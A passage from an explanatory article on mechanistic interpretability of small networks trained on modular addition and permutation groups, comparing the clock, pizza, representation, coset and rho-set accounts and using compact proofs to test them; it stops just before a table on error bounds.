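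Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. Each gradient lists how much the logit would change if each number in the embedding were slightly larger. The clock multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b, so the effect of a small change to a depends on b, and the two gradients generally differ. The pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so a given change has the same effect in either one. The measure is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. It equals 1, or 100%, if the gradients always point in the same direction.

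| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | ordinary |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Method | pizza | clock |

Model A's high symmetricity rules out the clock, which needs to multiply the two inputs, but it doesn't show that the model uses the pizza. Constant attention adds the two embeddings before any neuron receives them, so the gradients have to be nearly the same whatever the neurons do next. Zhong and colleagues use symmetricity to exclude the clock and treat distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza.

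More direct evidence comes from reducing each network to one circle at a time. Model A's accuracy then dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza algorithm predicts, while Model B's did not depend on a − b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The clock formula still explains most of the variance because it contains the same wave as the pizza formula and lacks only the factor that depends on a − b.

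When only one circle was left, Model B's scores for right answers varied with a + b, although the clock formula makes them all equal. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network still adds the angles almost perfectly but converts the result into scores less accurately.

Yip and colleagues trained a constant-attention transformer, like Model A, on addition mod 59 and fitted both formulas to its logits without removing any circles. This time the clock formula did better, explaining 98% of the variance against 86% for the pizza formula, because of a correction much like the accompanying pizzas. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency and weakly to twice that frequency, and the weak response adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)). This term is largest where the pizza's own score is smallest, so the total depends much less on a − b. When Yip and colleagues kept only the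 part of the logits that came from absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%.

A network can therefore average its inputs, as in the pizza method, and still produce scores that look like those of the clock method. A formula that fits the final scores is evidence about what the network computes, but it may not reveal the steps in between. Researchers disagree about whether the two methods are distinct in trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that both architectures implement the same algorithm.

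### Varying attention and width

Models A and B are two extremes, and Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks between them. They introduced an attention rate α, which mixes the two kinds of attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Here M is the table of proportions that ordinary attention uses, and J is a table of the same size filled with ones. A rate of 0 gives Model A and a rate of 1 gives Model B. One set of runs had a width (the number of values in each embedding) of 128 and randomly chosen rates. A second set also varied the width, from 32 to 512, and a third used two, three or four layers.

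Among one-layer networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly produced clocks. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to produce mostly clocks. In Zhong and colleagues' explanation, extra width lets the layers that compute weighted sums handle more numbers at once, but each attention proportion remains a single number.

The paper calls the change from one method to the other a sharp phase transition, comparing it to water freezing. But it also describes the change as continuous and suggests that some networks near the boundary may be hybrids, using the clock method on some circles and the pizza method on others.

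Ordinary attention allows a network to learn the clock but does not guarantee that it will. After several tries at a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues got such a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a symmetricity of 99.5%, which makes it a pizza by their criteria. In another network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded. The two methods and the transition between them still appeared under several changes to the setup, including adding an equals sign and replacing the ReLU with a smoother function.

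Giving the neurons the two embeddings side by side, instead of their sum, had a much larger effect. Zhong and colleagues tried this in networks with no attention and a single layer of neurons. These networks had very high distance irrelevance, which normally suggests a clock, but they had no attention layer to do the clock's multiplication. Their scores were similar to the clock's but did not match them, and their embeddings were circular less often than those of similar networks that added the embeddings. High distance irrelevance is therefore good evidence that a network is not using the pizza, but it is not sufficient evidence that the network is using the clock.

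### The networks that were neither

The worked example shows why Zhong and colleagues called the pizza less intuitive but still comprehensible. Someone who can read a clock knows how to add by moving round the dial. Hardly anyone would think of averaging two positions and doubling the result, or expect addition to have trouble with 9 + 3 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial. Still, every step is school trigonometry. The pizza was alien in the sense of being unfamiliar, but it has a short description that people can follow and use to predict which pairs will cause trouble.

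Most of the networks in the experiment had no such description. To select networks for the comparison, Zhong and colleagues defined a measure called circularity. It takes the four largest principal components of the embedding, finds the share of each that a single wave can reproduce, and averages the four shares. Models A and B both score about 99.8%. The researchers counted a network as circular if it scored at least 99.5%, and by this standard most networks failed:

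| Layers | Share of fully accurate networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The finding about the boundary between clocks and pizzas therefore applies to roughly a third of the one-layer networks. All the others also answered every pair correctly, but Zhong and colleagues did not work out how and left that analysis to future work. In one of these networks, the largest component arranged the numbers roughly along a line, and in another, the three largest components traced a looping curve in space.

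These figures do not show that most networks use an unknown algorithm. The cut-off is strict, since a network whose four components are each 99% a single wave would fail it. Principal components are also, as *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) describes them, a loose approximation of the circles in an embedding, which a Fourier transform shows more clearly. If two circles are about equally large, principal component analysis can blend their waves, and the network will score badly even though both circles are there.

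McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, say they have answered the open questions about non-circular embeddings. In a network trained on addition mod 91, they calculated the frequency of each principal component. Two components with the same frequency, such as 8, formed a circle when plotted against each other. Pairs with different frequencies, such as 35 and 8, instead formed a Lissajous curve, the looping path of a point that swings side to side at one rate and up and down at another.

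This convincingly explains the looping curves, but it can't account for the low circularity scores by itself. Circularity is measured separately for each component, so a pure wave gets the maximum score whatever the frequencies of the other components. A network that fails the test must have at least one component that is not close to a pure wave. That component could be a blend of ordinary circles or a sign of a different method. To find out which, researchers would have to analyze the failed networks one by one, as Zhong and colleagues did with the pizza.

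## Networks that multiply permutations: representations or cosets

The clock and the pizza came from different architectures, but two teams studying permutations described different algorithms in the same kind of network, trained on the same table. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network turns permutations into matrices and multiplies them, a method they named group composition via representations. Later the same year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that the network instead sorts permutations into equal-sized blocks, called cosets, without multiplying matrices, a method they named the coset circuit.

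### Permutations as matrices

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product. For permutations, the matrices can be made of zeros and ones. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) turns the list (x, y, z) into (y, x, z), so it represents swapping the first two of three objects.

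The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, from top left to bottom right. For a permutation matrix, the trace is the number of objects that stay where they are. In the example it is 1, because only the third object stays. The character of a representation is the function that gives the trace for each group element.

No permutation changes a list whose entries are all equal, such as (1, 1, 1). Splitting that direction off from these matrices leaves smaller ones, 2 × 2 for three objects and 4 × 4 for five. The smaller matrices form the standard representation, which is called irreducible because it cannot be split further. The trace of each matrix is the number of objects the permutation keeps in place, minus one.

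S5 has seven irreducible representations. The trivial one assigns the number 1 to every permutation, so it is useless for calculation. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made up of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made up of an odd number. The standard representation has dimension 4, as does a variant that multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. Two more have dimension 5, and the last has dimension 6.

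The squares of the seven dimensions add up to 120, the number of permutations in S5. Any list of 120 numbers, one per permutation, is therefore a weighted sum of the matrix entries in exactly one way, just as any list of 113 numbers is a weighted sum of waves on 113 points around a circle. So a network that uses only a few of the representations is sparse in the same sense as one that uses only a few frequencies.

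### Group composition via representations

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed works for any finite group. Writing ρ for the representation and c⁻¹ for the inverse of c, its steps are:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output map gives each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), the trace of the matrix for abc⁻¹.

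If c is the right answer, then abc⁻¹ is the identity. The identity's matrix has ones along its diagonal, so its trace equals d, the dimension of the representation.

The identity matrix has the largest trace of any matrix in the representation. Repeating any element of a finite group enough times gives the identity, so its matrix cannot keep stretching or shrinking anything. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it multiplies vectors in certain directions, must therefore have absolute value 1, though some may be complex. The trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues, so it equals d only if they are all 1, which is true only of the identity matrix.

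Whether the right answer wins outright depends on the representation. In the standard representation every permutation has its own matrix, so there are no ties. The sign representation has just two values, so 60 of the 120 answers tie for first place. The characters of S5 show how the two work together:

| How c differs from the right answer | Number of answers | Standard | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
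| not at all | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| one swap | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| a cycle of three objects | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| a cycle of four objects | 30 | 0 | −1 |
| a cycle of five objects | 24 | −1 | 1 |
| a cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 |

Under the standard representation, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the ten that are one swap away from the correct one. The sign representation lowers the scores of these ten, so adding it widens the correct answer's lead over them.

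Modular addition is a special case. When p is odd, its irreducible representations, apart from the trivial one, are 2 × 2 rotation matrices, one for each frequency. With w = 2πk/p as before, the matrix for a has the rows (cos(wa), −sin(wa)) and (sin(wa), cos(wa)), and Nanda and colleagues found these values in the embedding. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the rotation for a + b, so the clock's trigonometric identities are an instance of matrix multiplication. The trace in the third step is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the clock's score.

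Chughtai and colleagues thank Joe Benton and Sam Marks for a conversation at a party that started the project, and for seeing the connection between representation theory and S5. Marks contributed the core of the algorithm, and Nanda developed the complete version. At least part of this method therefore seems to have come from mathematicians thinking about the task, whereas Nanda had to find the clock algorithm by inspecting weights.

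### The evidence from S5

Chughtai and colleagues began with the logits, which they could check without looking inside the network. A weighted sum of the characters of the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The other representations contributed nothing. When the researchers replaced the real logits with this sum, the loss fell by 70%.

A table of embeddings for 120 permutations can have a rank of up to 120, but in this network the rank was 17, with 16 dimensions for the entries of the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrices and one for the sign representation. These two representations accounted for almost all the variance in both embedding tables and about 94% of the variance in the output map.

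The neurons divided just as neatly. Of the 128, seven handled only the sign, 119 handled only the standard representation and two never fired. For the sign neurons, Chughtai and colleagues could write down the multiplication in full. If s and t are the signs of the two inputs, each either 1 or −1, then

|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st

and four ReLUs are enough to make the two absolute values. The pizza network builds its approximation to a doubled angle from the same ingredients, but here the result is exact because there are only four cases.

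The 119 standard neurons had no such formula. The entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) explained about 77% of the variance in their outputs, while the product ρ(ab), which the algorithm needs, explained only 11.3%. None of the three explained the remaining 12%. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that this remainder was a by-product of multiplying with a single layer of ReLUs. They expected the multiplication to resemble the sign case, but they did not work out the mechanism.

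They did show that the small ρ(ab) component mattered. From the neuron outputs they recovered the standard matrices with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸, and then they intervened:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the neuron outputs with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove ρ(ab) for the sign representation | 0.0009 |
| Remove ρ(ab) for the standard representation | 7.55 |

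Without the standard component, the network does worse than guessing uniformly among the 120 answers, which would give a loss of 4.79. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not change the loss. These tests show that the network depends on quantities that vary like the entries of ρ(ab), but they don't show whether it gets those quantities by multiplying matrices.

### Weak and strong universality

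Chughtai and colleagues wanted to know whether networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, as the universality hypothesis holds. If they do, someone who dissects one network can expect the findings to apply to others. The researchers distinguished strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, from weak universality, in which models share underlying principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

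To compare the two, the team trained networks on seven groups:

- addition mod 113 and mod 118
- the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides
- the permutations of five objects and of six
- the even permutations of five objects

For each group, they trained four networks without attention and four transformers from different random starts, 56 networks in all. In every network, the embeddings contained the matrix entries of a limited set of representations, and the neurons contained traces of ρ(ab). They took this as evidence for weak universality.

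Strong universality did not hold, because networks with the same architecture learned different representations. In 50 further networks trained on S5, the sign and standard representations appeared most often. The product of those two and the two 5-dimensional representations appeared less often, and the 6-dimensional representation never appeared. Most often a network learned two representations, but some learned more. Transformers consistently learned fewer than the networks without attention, despite having more parameters.

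Chughtai and colleagues had expected the networks to learn the easiest representations, those of the lowest dimension. The networks did learn the sign representation first, but they learned the standard representation much more often than its variant, although both have dimension 4 and the variant performs better for the same total size of weights.

The evidence for weak universality is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits of one S5 network, but only 39%, 59% and 60% in the survey's three other S5 networks without attention. For permutations of six objects, the range was 35% to 64%. Only the two modular addition tasks gave consistently high figures, all above 92%. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ReLUs' imperfect multiplication rather than to a different algorithm. That is plausible, but with 40%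 or more of the variance unexplained, another account could still fit.

### Sorting permutations into cosets

Stander and colleagues based their account on subgroups. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. For example, six of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects leave the fourth object in place. These six form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives one of the six.

Applying each of the subgroup's six permutations and then swapping the first and fourth places gives six new permutations, all of which put the fourth object in first place. These six form a coset of the subgroup. Swapping the fourth place with the second or third instead gives two more cosets. Together, the subgroup and these three cosets contain each of the 24 permutations exactly once.

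Cosets come in two kinds, left and right, because order matters. Doing the swap first, and then each of the six, gives a different block, made up of the six permutations that move the first object to fourth place. For a few subgroups, called normal subgroups, the left and right cosets are the same. The even permutations of five objects form one such subgroup, and the odd permutations are its only other coset.

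When the subgroup is normal, the cosets of two permutations determine the coset of their product. For instance, the product of two odd permutations is always even. The network's sign neurons do this calculation, so the two teams agree about them. The teams disagree about the rest of the network because S5 has no other useful normal subgroup.

### A neuron that follows one object

Stander and colleagues found that the other neurons use pairs of subgroups instead. Their main example pairs the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place with the 24 that leave object 5 in place. These two subgroups share a coset, the 24 permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 5.

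To detect whether the combined permutation is in that shared coset, a neuron needs two pieces of information: the place where the first permutation sends the object in place 1, and the place from which the second permutation moves an object to place 5. The combined permutation moves the object from place 1 to place 5 exactly when these two places are the same.

A neuron can make this comparison by addition alone. In the example, the first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the preactivation, according to where it sends the object. The second contributes the same values with the opposite sign. If the values follow the order of the places, the sums are:

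| First permutation sends the object to | Second takes from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 | from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| place 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| place 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| place 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| place 4 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| place 5 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The contributions cancel only along the diagonal, where the two places agree and the product lies in the shared coset.

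The ReLU then turns the negative sums into zero. A positive output proves that the product is outside the coset, but an output of zero is ambiguous. All 25 combinations in the table are equally common, and 15 of them give zero, but only five of those 15 are on the diagonal. Other neurons, such as one with all its signs reversed, have to compensate for this. Stander and colleagues found that a typical coset had about four neurons, though the number ranged from one to fifteen.

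When such a neuron fires, the output map lowers the scores of all the permutations in its coset and raises the others. With neurons for every object and every place, the network can test all 25 conditions of the form "object 3 ends up in place 2", which together determine the permutation. For each place, four of the five groups of neurons fire, and the object that belongs there is the one whose group stays silent.

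Every trained network had at least a few neurons for subgroups that leave one object in place, but many also used other subgroups, sometimes with only one or two neurons each.

### Testing the coset circuit

To check how common such neurons are, Stander and colleagues compared how much a neuron's values vary within the cosets of a subgroup with how much they vary overall. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so they could try every one for every neuron. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on the permutations of six objects. The networks formed many different circuits, but cosets could describe the vast majority of them.

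In an ablation, the researchers kept only the neurons that concentrated strongly on a single irreducible representation, which left accuracy at 98.2% for S5 and 100% for S6. Removing those neurons instead reduced accuracy to 8% and 4%. Group composition via representations also implies that the network relies on those neurons, so this test can't favour either the representation account or the coset account.

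The interventions were more specific. Stander and colleagues changed one property of the circuit at a time and averaged the results over the 128 S5 networks:

| Intervention | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | about 22.4 |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
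| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

Swapping the embeddings reduced the network's accuracy to chance, as expected if one embedding stores left cosets and the other stores right cosets. The cancellation on the diagonal survives when both signs are reversed but not when only one is.

The coset circuit predicts that the last intervention will improve the network, although replacing a network's nonlinear function after training would normally ruin it. With the absolute value, all the sums off the diagonal become positive, so each neuron's output is unambiguous. Stander and colleagues also added random noise to the neurons. Noise that tended to raise the values reduced accuracy to 88%, while noise that tended to lower them left it at 98%. This difference fits a circuit in which zero has a special meaning.

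### Where the two accounts conflict

Stander and colleagues recreated the original set-up exactly, using the published code and personal communication from the earlier team, and replicated its results. But they couldn't find any mechanism in the network that multiplies matrices. They regard this as the root problem with the earlier analysis, because without a detailed proposal for how the neurons carry out the second step, Chughtai and colleagues had little to test by intervention.

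Stander and colleagues also argued that the match between logits and characters does not favour matrix multiplication over cosets. Suppose a network uses only cosets and gives answer c one point for every object that c puts in the right place. The number of points, minus one, is the standard character of abc⁻¹. A perfect version of this coset circuit would thus produce the same scores that group composition via representations predicts. They proved a general version of this result, which weakens the 84.8% figure as evidence for either side.

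The behaviour of individual neurons supports the coset explanation. None of the three steps in the representation method requires a neuron to have the same value for all 24 permutations in a block. Stander and colleagues also found that neurons for the same coset had similar effects on the output, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was practically zero for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type.

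Chughtai and colleagues had seen signs of cosets. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the permutations formed clusters that matched the cosets of a subgroup with 12 elements. The subgroup differed from run to run, and the plotting method involves chance, so they were unsure whether the clusters meant anything and reported them in an appendix.

The coset circuit also has a gap, because it does not explain why each neuron belongs to a single irreducible representation. The cosets of one 12-element subgroup of S5, for example, would normally involve the standard representation and one of dimension 5 in roughly equal parts. In the trained networks, the values for the different cosets were arranged so that all but one representation cancelled out. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain this. They also argue that the two accounts cannot be the same theory in different words,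 because S5 has 156 subgroups and only seven irreducible representations.

The accounts also differ in scope. Since 113 is prime, addition mod 113 has no subgroups except the whole group and the identity alone, so there are no useful exact cosets on which to build a circuit. The representation account covers that task unchanged. McCracken and colleagues later loosened the definition of a coset to extend the coset account to modular addition.

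Neither Chughtai nor Nanda appears to have published a reply. The exchange seems to have been friendly, since Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions throughout the project.

### What observation and intervention left open

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, re-examined the same kind of network and found that in every model, each neuron belonged to one irreducible representation and was also constant on cosets. Both earlier teams had therefore described the neurons correctly, but according to Wu and colleagues, neither had explained precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

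The representation account does not explain how the network does the multiplication. The coset account relies on numbers that cancel when the product is in the coset. Many sets of numbers do this, but some would make a poor circuit because they would also nearly cancel when the product is outside the coset. The account does not explain which set the network learns, or exactly what the output map does with the results.

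The interventions are weaker evidence for the coset circuit than they first appeared, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a model for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. A successful intervention therefore does not rule out rival explanations, although a failed one would have counted strongly against the coset circuit.

A more recent attempt to distinguish the accounts by observation was also inconclusive. *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, a 2026 forum post, describes transformers trained on two 104-element groups that have identical character tables but different subgroups. In the 105 pairs of runs in which both networks generalised, a simple classifier could often identify the product's coset from a network's internal activity, but on average it did no better than a classifier that used only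 the representations already present in the network.

The author concludes that cosets add nothing to the representation account, but concedes that the experiments do not show that the network multiplies matrices. The test covered only normal subgroups, while the neurons that Stander and colleagues describe mostly depend on subgroups that are not normal, so the result provides little evidence about the disputed part of their account. Direct ablation was not possible because the directions that carried coset information filled all 64 dimensions of the network's internal state.

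Later work has made the choice between the two accounts less stark. Wu and colleagues combined them in a third account, based on small sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation only permute. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that training leads to representations.

### How strange the method looked

The two descriptions differ in how strange they make the network seem. Chughtai and colleagues at first thought multiplying 4 × 4 matrices and taking traces was an overly complex way to combine permutations. They took it as evidence that the functions "natural to humans and natural to networks are fundamentally different". But the blogger mapreader4, who also learned the method, calls it "relatively simple" in *A short replication of Bilal Chughtai's paper "A Toy Model of Universality"*.

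The coset circuit took longer to find. Stander and colleagues describe many dead ends before they noticed a neuron whose values were almost constant on the cosets of a 20-element subgroup, which they found "so strange and unexpected" that they kept looking. Yet the circuit's most common form is close to how a person would combine two permutations by hand, following each object through the first rearrangement and then through the second. The neuron for places 1 and 5 checks one such path. The cosets the team first noticed have no equally simple description in terms of where single objects go, so the comparison with working by hand does not apply to networks that rely on them.

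## Testing an explanation: proofs of accuracy and rival circuits

Interventions could not settle whether the permutation networks use representations or cosets, so Wu and colleagues tested whether an explanation could be used to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to do this, but a wrong or vague description would not make it possible.

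### Turning a description into a guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposed testing an explanation of a network by using it to prove how accurate the network is, and tried this on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. A program called the verifier takes the network's weights and a description of how the network works, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound holds even if the description is false. The record of the verifier's run is a mathematical proof of the bound, so a faster verifier gives a shorter proof.

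Two trivial verifiers mark the extremes. One runs the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, which gives the exact accuracy without using any understanding of how the network works. The other instantly returns a lower bound of 0%, which is always correct but useless. A good description of the network should allow a verifier in between, which guarantees a high accuracy with less work than checking every pair. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method therefore judges an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

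The verifiers that Wu and colleagues wrote for S5 have four steps:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the description exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer beats the best wrong answer in the ideal network.
3. Find an upper limit on how far the differences between the two networks could shrink that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

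### Five vectors in four dimensions

The description that Wu and colleagues tested starts from the standard representation of S5, whose 4 × 4 matrices act on a four-dimensional space. That space contains five vectors that the matrices only exchange with one another. They are built from the five lists (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, which a permutation also exchanges with one another. Subtracting the average, 0.2, from every entry of each list gives the five vectors. The first is (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2), whose entries add up to zero. Lists of five numbers that add up to zero form a four-dimensional space, because any four entries determine the fifth.

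The five vectors are equally long, and the angle between any two is about 104.5 degrees. They are the four-dimensional counterpart of the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set, meaning a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irreducible representation ρ permute among themselves. They extracted other ρ-sets directly from the weights of trained networks. The vectors formed a tetrahedron for the permutations of four objects and an icosahedron for the even permutations of five.

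In the circuit they propose, the score of a possible answer z for the inputs x and y is

score(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors b and b′ in the ρ-set, and a is a fixed vector that all the pairs share. Each pair needs its own neuron, so a ρ-set of five vectors needs 25. (Sometimes several neurons share the work of one pair.)

For S5, the formula describes the neurons from the coset account that track one object. The vectors b and b′ represent the places where the object's path starts and ends, such as 1 and 5, and a assigns a value to each of the five places, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. As before, the preactivation is the value for x minus the value for y, and a positive result lowers the scores of all answers that move the object along this path.

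The coset account did not explain how such neurons combine. Every answer moves five objects, so five of the 25 neurons can penalise it. For the right answer, all five preactivations are zero, so there is no penalty. For a wrong answer, they still add up to zero, because each place's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. But if the five places have different values, some of the preactivations are not zero, so at least one must be positive and the answer is penalised. For example, if a wrong answer exchanges two objects and the preactivations are 2 and −2, the ReLU sets the −2 to zero but the 2 remains as a penalty.

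The formula also explains why the verifier can be fast. The scores depend on x, y and z only through the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z is the correct answer. Every input pair therefore produces the same 120 scores, assigned to the answers in a different order. The margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs, so running the ideal network once is enough to find it.

### Why both earlier accounts described the neurons correctly

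In the ρ-set account, the input weights of a neuron give each permutation g the value a · ρ(g)b. This is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), so the neuron belongs to a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The value also depends only on where ρ(g) sends b. When the set has five vectors, 24 permutations send b to each vector, and those 24 form a coset. The neuron is therefore constant on each coset, as Stander and colleagues had found.

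Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that a neuron with both properties must be a ρ-set neuron. If its values are constant on cosets, they can be written using matrices that permute those cosets. These matrices split into irreducible representations, and because the neuron belongs to only one, the other parts drop out, leaving a ρ-set.

Neither property is enough by itself. The character of the standard representation belongs to one representation, but it peaks only at the identity, so it is not constant on cosets. A function that equals 1 on one coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets, but it always contains the trivial representation and at least one other.

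*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts. It treats the ρ-set claim as essentially equivalent to a property of its own construction, in which each neuron's weights form a rank-one matrix within its representation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that training produces such matrices in networks that square their preactivations instead of using a ReLU. But rank one guarantees only the form a · ρ(g)b, where b could be any vector. The matrices of the standard representation send most vectors to 120 different vectors, one for each permutation, and a neuron built on such a b would not be constant on any useful cosets. The rank-one result therefore explains the representations better than it explains the cosets.

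ρ-sets also explain why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation much more often than its four-dimensional variant. The variant also reverses the vectors for every odd permutation. Its smallest ρ-set must contain the five vectors and their five opposites, which raises the number of neurons in a complete circuit from 25 to 100:

| Representation of S5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a complete circuit |
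|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| One of the two 5-dimensional ones | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| The other 5-dimensional one | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| 6-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

According to Wu and colleagues, this order matches how often the networks learned each representation, whereas the order by dimension does not. The 6-dimensional representation, which never appeared, would need 400 neurons, but the networks had only 128. This match is stronger support than another good fit would be, because Chughtai and colleagues collected the data before anyone proposed ρ-sets.

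### One hundred networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and ran three verifiers on each:

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The ρ-set verifier's guarantees averaged 50.4% because they were close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found two departures from the description. In some networks, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron. These networks tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, so training had probably left them with a poor solution. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs b and b′. The 55 networks outside these two groups had an average guarantee of 91.7%.

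The researchers identified the two departures only after the verifier had failed, so the 91.7% measures how well the description works where it applies, not how often it applies. Still, they sorted the networks by their weights rather than by the guarantee. In the networks that fit the description, replacing all the weights with their ideal versions also lowered the loss every time.

The ρ-set verifier saves a modest amount of time, running about three times as fast on S5. It still runs the neurons on every pair, but it does not calculate 120 scores for each. In principle, this reduces the work by a factor that grows with the size of the group. The 0.75 seconds excludes the time needed to find the ρ-sets in the weights. For that step, Wu and colleagues ran a clustering program several times and kept the result with the highest guarantee. This selection cannot make the guarantee too high,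 because a verifier never guarantees more than the true accuracy, whatever description it receives.

The coset verifier failed because it had to assume the worst about everything the coset account leaves unspecified, which allowed differences between the real and ideal networks much larger than the margins. Wu and colleagues don't conclude from this that the account is wrong. They accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves judgement. A low guarantee is only weak evidence against a description, even though a high one is strong evidence for it.

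Attempts to use the ρ-set description to guarantee a low loss, rather than high accuracy, gave no meaningful result. The description also failed for 48% of the networks trained on permutations of four objects and for 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five. In the S5 networks that did not fit it, every neuron still belonged to one representation and was constant on cosets. Each neuron could therefore be described briefly, but nobody had fully explained how the neurons together produced the right answers.

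### The same interventions without cosets

Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on addition mod 53, where a coset circuit is impossible because 53 is prime. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks for each task, with Stander and colleagues' results on the left:

| Intervention | Permutations of five objects | Addition mod 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
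| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that tends to raise the values | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that tends to lower the values | 98% | 83.17% |

Even replacing the ReLU with |t|, which had looked like the most specific test, reduced the loss in the mod 53 networks, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing ReLU(t) as t/2 + |t|/2. In a ρ-set circuit, the t/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so only the absolute values affect the answer. Using |t| therefore doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident. Any circuit in which the t/2 parts cancel would respond in the same way, whether or not it uses cosets.

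### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues had discovered that networks using the pizza algorithm approximate an integral. Wu and colleagues suspect that the neurons in the networks with missing pairs approximate the double sum in a similar way.

Earlier studies had checked what the ReLU layer does by running it on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues say this provides no understanding of the layer, since the same check would work on any layer. They wanted to bound the layer's error using only its weights.

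Each neuron acts as one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's preferred direction, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so within a rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the preferred direction. Adding up these maximum differences gives an upper bound on the total error. The slope limit is the same for all inputs and answers, so one pass over the neurons bounds the error for every case.

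The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely adds mod 59 and uses four main frequencies. The table gives errors as a share of the integral's average size, so a guaranteed limit of 100% or more would be worthless:

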